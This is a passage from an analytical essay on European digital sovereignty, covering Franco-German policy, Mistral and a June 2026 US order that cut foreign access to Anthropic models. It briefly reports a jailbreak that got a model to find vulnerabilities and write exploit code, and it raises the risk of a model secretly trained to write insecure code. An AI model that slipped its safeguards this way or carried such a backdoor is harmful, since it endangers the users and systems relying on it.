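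The commitments were more concrete. Companies pledged to invest more than €12 billion, according to the German Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*. Some of this private money would presumably have gone into the same projects without the summit. Paris and Berlin also asked for the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for very large platforms, to cover cloud services. The Commission opened three market investigations into cloud computing under the act, two of which could bring individual services under its rules.

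France and Germany also set up a task force to define a European digital service, develop indicators of sovereignty and shape policy tools for sectors such as cloud and AI, according to Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence*. Officials from the German digital ministry (BMDS), the Chancellery and the French economy ministry's enterprise directorate did the drafting, BMDS's *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026) reports. They delivered the definition and the indicators on 17 June 2026.

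The French and German governments' *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty as the capacity to develop, use, adapt and control digital technology independently, with "final decision-making authority" over one's own processes. It divides this into six dimensions: enforcing one's own rules, mastering the technology, creating economic value in the EU, protecting data, being able to replace a supplier, and having resilient infrastructure. The paper creates no duty to spend money and places no conditions on private buyers. It excludes defence and national security, where member states decide alone.

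Its most important criterion is that a provider's top holding company should be based in the EU or, where the risks allow it, in a "trusted international partner state". France wanted this preference for European ownership, and Germany has now signed it. The exception for trusted partners could let American companies qualify. The governments describe these partners as states that respect human rights, democracy, the rule of law and basic data protection, and that meet Europe's own sovereignty requirements, but they name no country. A German official could read this as including the United States for most purposes, while a French one could answer that the United States fails on data protection because of the CLOUD Act. This vagueness probably made agreement possible.

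Stéfane Fermigier, co-chair of the French open-source business association CNLL, welcomed the Franco-German paper as a real gain in doctrine and praised its ownership criterion, the place it gives to open source and its view that sovereignty concerns private companies too. But Fermigier (2026), in *Commentaire — Sur le Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty*, complains that it came two weeks after the Commission had proposed its cloud law, too late to influence the draft. He also objects that the paper allows strengths in one dimension to offset weaknesses in another, which he thinks would let Bleu and S3NS qualify, two French-owned cloud services built on Microsoft and Google technology.

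He is right about the mechanism. The Commission's cloud framework avoids the problem by letting buyers set a minimum level for each objective, while the joint paper includes no such minimum. His examples fit less well, because both services have French parent companies and would pass the ownership test outright. They could not easily replace the American software they run on, so a minimum level for replaceability would do more to exclude them than a stricter rule on headquarters.

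Large French customers have declined to take part. CIGREF, which represents big companies as users of technology, says digital sovereignty is a matter for the state alone, and told Fermigier that its members consider the joint definition irrelevant to them. He answers that most of the €264 billion a year Europe spends on American cloud and software comes from its members' budgets. That can't be right, since the estimate covers all of Europe and CIGREF is a French association, but he is right on the broader point that a preference binding only public buyers leaves most of the market unchanged.

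In Germany, the internet industry association eco (2026) supports the definition but opposes "blanket rules on country of origin" and wants providers to be judged by the requirements they meet. A month later, at the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026), the two governments promised to "significantly reduce dependencies on non-European tech suppliers", but also to preserve open markets and keep working with leading AI nations. They will have to be more precise when they negotiate the cloud law. Critics of the draft law, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). At the end of November, LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's advantage for European suppliers may not survive into the final text.

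### What the two governments are buying

Purchases are better evidence of intent than definitions, but most of the known purchases are still plans. In June 2026 the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that French intelligence would replace AI tools from Palantir, an American data-analysis company, with those of ChapsVision, a French one. Sun Media, in a Chinese-language summary of foreign reports, adds that France has set aside about $5.3 billion to buy domestic digital tools. Replacing Palantir's tools will take time, because analysts have to move their data and learn the new system before they can stop using the old one.

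Intelligence is also the easiest case for European preference, because the data are extremely sensitive and a spy agency can justify paying for a less convenient product. Intelligence work falls under national security, which the joint definition excludes. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what France would do for a tax office or a hospital.

Germany plans to commission Deutsche Telekom and the software company SAP to build an AI platform that is independent of both the United States and China, according to the same summary. If the platform uses the same kind of Nvidia chips as Telekom's Munich data centre, only its operators and software can be independent for now. Even so, it would give German authorities a supplier outside American jurisdiction, and the order would put Merz's anchor-customer idea into practice.

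Office software may be a more demanding test than a new AI platform, because replacing it would affect far more staff, and they would notice every missing function. Merz promised "sovereign digital workplaces" across the federal administration within three years, but did not say whether it would drop Microsoft Office. Parts of the Chancellery already use openDesk, an open-source alternative to Microsoft's office programs that is closely related to a French government suite. Blankertz says that the summit's most tangible Franco-German product was a European text editor, and that most citizens might find it more useful than a frontier model.

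### Mistral as a national champion

Both governments have also backed Mistral. Blankertz reports that at the summit Mistral and SAP announced what they called Europe's first fully sovereign AI stack, and France and Germany pledged to adopt its products over those of large American companies. By June 2026 Le Hénanff was citing the first applications as proof that European AI can serve administrations and businesses. Measured results would be more convincing than her statement, because France had already committed to using the products.

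Three researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. It became known for open-weight models, though it has not published the weights of every model and withheld those of the first version of Mistral Large in 2024. It now sells computing capacity, custom training and software for building AI agents as well as models.

In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led a funding round in Mistral, investing €1.3 billion for a stake of about 11%. By June 2026 Mistral was in talks to raise money at nearly double its September 2025 valuation, according to Dina (2026), in *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation*. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round by a European technology company.

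Mistral reports more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus, HSBC and ASML itself, but the announcement contains no revenue figure. The valuation therefore reflects what investors expect, and some of them may expect governments to keep buying.

The latest funding round makes Mistral an unusual national champion. South Korea's Samsung led the round. The co-leads were the American investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, describes as the European Commission's. The private firm EQT manages that fund. Other investors included the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, Nvidia, Salesforce's venture arm and funds managed by BlackRock.

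### How much independence Mistral provides

Foreign investment in Mistral is a smaller problem than it looks from the list of investors. All the investors in the round together get at most about 14% of the company for their €3 billion (3 / 21 = 0.14). Having American minority shareholders does not bring Mistral under the CLOUD Act, although doing business in the United States might expose it to American courts. A takeover would be more serious, and venture investors eventually want to sell, while the buyers with the most money are American. The joint paper calls for protecting companies against takeovers that threaten security. France has the legal power to block one, but doing so would stop investors from taking the best offer.

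Mistral's dependence on American hardware is deeper. The company describes itself as the only AI company building "the full stack", by which it means models, computing infrastructure and the products on top, but this stack does not include chips. Its computing service uses Nvidia processors, so it is as exposed to an American export ban as the gigafactories would be. Nvidia has a reason to keep supplying Mistral because it owns shares in the company, but it would still have to comply with a ban.

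Dependence on American distribution is easier to fix. Mistral has also sold its models through Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds, where many customers already keep their data. A French company that uses a Mistral model on Azure still has an American provider and the same legal exposure as before. To reduce that exposure, the company would have to move the work to Mistral's data centres, another European provider or its own machines.

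The strongest models still come from American laboratories, and Mistral does not claim otherwise. In its announcement, it describes reaching the frontier as a goal and does not compare its models with any rival's. It argues that customers no longer ask who has the most powerful model, but how to use AI without giving up control. This argument is convenient for a company that is behind, though it may describe some buyers accurately. Mistral's record funding round, which has to pay for research, computing capacity and international expansion, would not cover the minimum cost of one AI gigafactory.

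Mistral's best answer is that customers can run its published models themselves. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that running a model takes less computing than training it. A small language model works on an ordinary computer, and a large one needs a powerful server. Suppose a hospital installs a Mistral model on its own server to summarize patient records. The records stay in the building, so no American provider could be ordered to hand them over. The installed copy would keep working if the United States imposed sanctions, or if Mistral went bankrupt or raised its prices. The hospital only needs a model that summarizes records well enough, even if better models exist.

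This protection weakens over time, because an installed model does not improve by itself and its server will eventually need replacement chips. A hospital may not mind using a two-year-old model, but a software company whose competitors have much better coding agents will lose business. A security team defending a power grid with a weak model against attackers with a strong one is even worse off. Such users still depend on the American model, because going without it is too harmful. Running a model locally also does little to address the economic fear, since the server's chips still come from Nvidia or another American designer.

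Any open-weight model protects a hospital in this way, wherever its maker is based. Mistral is particularly valuable because, as a European company, it can keep producing new models and support them under European law if foreign laboratories stop publishing theirs. But the more freely customers can run Mistral's models without Mistral, the less they need to pay it, and the harder it becomes to fund the next model. The company therefore has to earn its money from cloud services and software, which make customers dependent on a supplier again, although that supplier is French.

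### The case against favouring one company

A government that directs its orders to Mistral risks exchanging an American lock-in for a European one. The joint paper itself recommends using several suppliers and having a plan for leaving each of them. Public bodies are now among Mistral's owners and promised customers, so they have a financial reason to overlook a better bid from a rival. Companies that might have become better than Mistral will find it harder to raise money if investors believe Mistral has already won. Blankertz asks more generally whether European companies would behave differently from American ones once governments had relaxed the rules and venture capital had a larger role.

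The argument for backing one champion is that training frontier models is so expensive that €3 billion divided among ten laboratories would probably produce none. France and Germany seem to accept this argument only in part. At their July 2026 meeting, they promised to strengthen a whole "frontier AI ecosystem" through their European Frontier AI initiative. They expected a third country to join before the end of the summer, but had not yet set up the entities that would run the initiative.

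The cost argument supports concentrating money for research and training, where scale matters. It is a much weaker reason to concentrate procurement. A ministry can require a model that it can run on its own servers and replace later, and let every European supplier compete for the contract. Mistral would still win many of those contracts.

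## Whether the American pursuit of AI dominance strengthened the case

A European ministry that chooses Mistral for security reasons is protecting itself against something Washington might do. Since January 2025, the US government has made that risk much easier to imagine. But much of what Europeans quote is talk about winning, and the government's actions were fewer and more ambiguous.

### What Washington said and did

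Within days of returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Vice-President JD Vance told a Paris summit that February that the United States led in AI and that "our administration plans to keep it that way". He also complained about foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting the "full AI technology stack" to every country willing to join an American AI alliance.

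None of this is a threat to cut off an ally. A government that wants its companies to dominate a market wants customers, and according to the plan, countries that cannot buy American AI will turn to rivals. But the more successful the export drive is, the more damage a later cutoff would do to Europe.

In August 2025 Trump went further, threatening extra tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. He did not name the EU, but its digital laws were an obvious target. The chip threat mattered more for this debate than the familiar threat of tariffs, because an American president had now publicly proposed restricting access to technology as a penalty for regulating American technology companies.

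US sanctions can cut off a person's email without a specific order to do so, because they generally forbid American companies to provide services to anyone listed. Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, lost his email account this way. Microsoft says it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had moved to Proton.

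In February 2026, according to Reuters, the State Department sent a cable instructing American diplomats to lobby against foreign data sovereignty laws, arguing that they raise costs and restrict AI and cloud services. This is ordinary trade diplomacy. It shows that Washington opposes a European remedy for dependence on American technology, but not that it would exploit that dependence.

### The June 2026 shutoff

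Anthropic, a leading American AI laboratory, released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that used it to find and fix security holes in software.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it had to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working.

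The government cited national security in its letter but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting the model past its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says weaker models already on the market could do the same. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the New York Times reported that some officials involved later considered the Amazon report misleading for much the same reason.

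Washington restored access for Americans first. On 26 June it allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again, while users abroad did not know when they would regain access, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The day before, Anthropic had still been negotiating Mythos access for its international partners. The EU had a particular grievance because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of talks, and it lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

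French politicians, who face a presidential election in 2027, reacted fastest. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative candidate, warned that a dependent nation "can be unplugged overnight". Jordan Bardella, of the far right, wanted faster support for Mistral. Rennolds's *'Wake-up call'* also quotes the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders, who asked in the same post for his Fable 5 back and for Dutch models. The Commission said that such export controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, describes the shutoff as a step towards making such cutoffs normal.

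The direct harm was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on general release for three days, not long enough for a hospital to come to depend on it.

### Whether it was a kill switch

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks the Europeans overreacted. He says American officials responded hastily to an alleged jailbreak with the only tool they had. He argues that the White House could coerce its allies with less harm to itself than by ordering its most profitable companies to turn customers away. He adds that the administration understands that cutoffs drive buyers elsewhere, since in 2025 it relaxed controls on Nvidia chips for China partly to avoid handing the market to Huawei. He also worries that the fear itself could break up a Western AI alliance that both sides need against China.

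The legal half of the argument comes from *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026). Export controls apply to foreigners' access to technology, so an order based on them has to name foreigners. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to stopping them. The United States has no agency that can recall an AI model the way a dangerous drug can be recalled. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for all users, which suggests they were not trying to reserve it for Americans. Christakis also points out that Europeans have long wanted governments to restrain dangerous AI, as the US government had tried to do in this case.

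Another possible explanation is a domestic feud. Bove (2026) recalls in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. If officials wanted to punish Anthropic, its European customers were affected but were not the target.

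This explanation is convincing for 12 June but less so for 26 June, when officials readmitted American institutions while allied ones waited. They had had two weeks to find something better than a rule about foreigners. They may also have had a security reason for the later decision, since Semafor reports American concern that partners too closely linked to China had gained access to Mythos, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. But the decision would also have kept out a French power company defending its grid.

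A hospital that loses its software is equally badly off whether the cause is panic in Washington or blackmail, but the motive affects which remedy would work. A notice period and an agreed procedure would help a great deal against panic, and Europe would not need its own models to get them, but it needs another supplier to protect itself against blackmail.

Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to build an AI supply chain, including critical minerals, that does not depend on China. His main request was guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models, but Reiners reports that he came home without even an informal promise. The G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June, but American controls have tightened since.

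The EU joined Pax Silica in late June anyway, after France lifted its objections. The EU had informal assurances that it would not have to copy American chip export controls, such as those on ASML's machines, so it kept its best source of leverage. Europe depends on China for minerals and evidently still preferred American partners for minerals even two or three weeks after the shutoff.

Washington's refusal does not prove that it plans a cutoff. Governments dislike giving up a power they may want in an emergency, and a promise from this administration might not bind the next. Still, Reiners himself wants the United States to give the guarantee, and he concedes much of the European case when he writes that it seeks allies' loyalty "while reserving the right to leverage its dominance when convenient". Trump's threat about chips also weakens the claim that Washington would always choose some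 other means of pressure.

### How much of the demand came from American pressure

The demand for independence predates both of Trump's terms. In 2012 the French state put money into two "sovereign" clouds, Cloudwatt and Numergy, which both failed. Europeans also distrusted American technology under Barack Obama. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed that the agency was collecting data from American internet companies. The EU's highest court struck down transatlantic data agreements in 2015 and again in 2020, largely over American surveillance. Draghi's report appeared in September 2024 and Bria's EuroStack essay in October, a month before Trump won his second term.

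American pressure could still have strengthened an existing demand, and the people making that demand say it did. The March 2025 industry letter cites the Munich Security Conference, where Vance had attacked European governments a month earlier, and the American measures that followed. But many of the signatories sold cloud services before Munich and would have wanted public orders in any case. Proton, one of the signatories, later published a survey in which four out of five European consumers said that a company's use of European technology affects whether they choose it, according to TechSpot's *Many Europeans would avoid companies that rely on US tech firms* (2026). In 2025 a European Parliament committee called the geopolitical shift "an opportunity for European products and services". Commercial interest explains what the companies ask for, but American behaviour better explains why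 chancellors and ministers began to agree with them.

Governments and institutions then acted at some expense to themselves, which is stronger evidence than statements alone. The clearest case is the International Criminal Court, which decided later in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, the open-source suite that parts of the German Chancellery use. The court is small, but the link between an American act and this European purchase is very direct.

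Vance's Paris speech is unlikely to have caused the gigafactories, because the Commission announced money for them at the same summit on the same day. The tariff threat of August 2025 had no clear effect in either direction. Within two weeks the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, but that November it proposed to loosen parts of the AI Act. Parliament approved changes in June 2026 that campaigners say favour large American companies, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026). The Commission calls the changes simplification, and Merz wanted some of them for German machine makers, so American pressure may have had little influence on them.

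Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* (2026) reports that the Commission presented the draft cloud law on 3 June 2026. That was nine days before the shutoff, so the shutoff cannot have caused it. Draghi had recommended a law of the same name in 2024, chiefly to expand computing capacity. The tier that would keep non-European providers out of the most sensitive contracts came later, and is the part that American pressure most plausibly explains. The State Department's cable evidently did not deter the Commission.

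The shutoff has so far had very little effect on funding. Talks on Mistral's September funding round had presumably begun before the order, since Fortune (2026) reported them on 16 June. Also in September, von der Leyen played down competing with American frontier models, roughly the opposite of what Bardella had demanded in June. Budgets change slowly, though, and the EU's next long-term budget could be different.

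Trump's threats against Greenland gave Denmark an earlier and more alarming reason to act. Its government has set aside 80 million kroner for 2026 to 2029, or less than €3 million a year, to reduce dependence on large technology companies, according to Trindade Pereira (2026) in *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds*.

### What Europeans told pollsters

In June 2026 the Commission published a Special Eurobarometer, one of the EU's regular opinion studies. According to Europalov's *Digital Decade* (2026), it found that 85% of Europeans wanted to prioritise investment in EU-developed digital infrastructure, 82% wanted less dependence on technology from outside the EU, and 58% would switch to an EU provider even if it cost more. Such studies usually interview about 1,000 people per country in most member states, so sampling error is not the main reason to doubt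 the figures.

The poll's price question, as The Brussels Times describes it, was about a "slightly higher cost", which is much easier to accept than the cost of replacing a company's cloud provider. The question about dependence covered every country outside the EU, so it doesn't separate respondents who were thinking of China from those who were thinking of Trump. When the pollsters asked what would encourage people to switch, 50% chose security and reliability, and only 33% chose reduced dependence on non-EU countries.

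The study cannot show any effect of the shutoff, because the interviews took place in February and March. A single survey also cannot show what changed people's minds. Trindade Pereira quotes the researcher Johan Linåker, who links Danish attitudes to Greenland. Danes are the most willing to pay more, at 76%, but Croatians, who have faced no threat of annexation, tie with Swedes for second at 73%. Estonians are the least willing, at 35%.

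Fear of a cutoff was already widespread by then. *The urgent need for Europe* (Luna, 2026) reports that in March almost nine in ten Europeans told the Italian pollster SWG that an American block on digital services was plausible. After the shutoff, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Mehrheit der Europäer:innen befürwortet digitale Alternativen aus Europa* (2026) reported 67% support for European alternatives such as AI applications and social media. The two surveys used different questions, so they do not measure a change in opinion. A German study surveyed people in September 2024 and March 2026 and found a growing desire for European independence, but mainly in foreign and security policy, according to a summary by the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

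People also answer differently when the question is about their own purchases. For its *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2026), YouGov asked five samples of about 1,000 people in April 2026 to choose up to two things that mattered most in a technology provider. Between 40% and 45% of each sample chose price. Only 4% to 14% chose a headquarters in the EU "or an allied country", and some of those people may have counted the United States as an ally.

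### European or Chinese models

Distrust of American suppliers will not necessarily help European ones. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, argues in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026) that Europe is becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires". Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and Reiners thinks that Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi may be irresistible because they perform comparably to American models and cost much less to run. This slightly overstates their performance, since the best Chinese models are some months behind. But in Anthropic's tests after the shutoff, Kimi K2.7 found the same software vulnerabilities that had alarmed Washington when Fable 5 found them.

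*8 in 10 Europeans don't trust US, Chinese firms with data* (O'Regan, 2026) reports that Europeans trust Chinese technology companies even less than American ones. In a survey of six large EU countries, 93% did not trust Chinese firms with their personal data, compared with 84% for American firms. This distrust matters much less when a company runs a Chinese model on its own servers than when an app sends conversations to China. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over similar concerns.

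A Chinese model may also repeat the Chinese government's line on Taiwan, and a buyer cannot easily check whether the developer trained it to write insecure code in certain circumstances. The EU is becoming warier of Chinese technology, so regulators may restrict these models in sensitive sectors before buyers decide whether to use them.

There is little data on adoption. Longpre and colleagues studied downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2025 and put the Chinese share of recent downloads at about 17%, just ahead of the American share. Those figures don't show what European companies use, because they are more than a year old and cover the whole world, and many downloads never become working products.

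Distrust of American suppliers could therefore grow without helping European industry. If a bank in Milan replaces an American model with the Chinese model Qwen, run on its own machines, it depends less on the United States, but European developers such as Mistral earn nothing from the switch.
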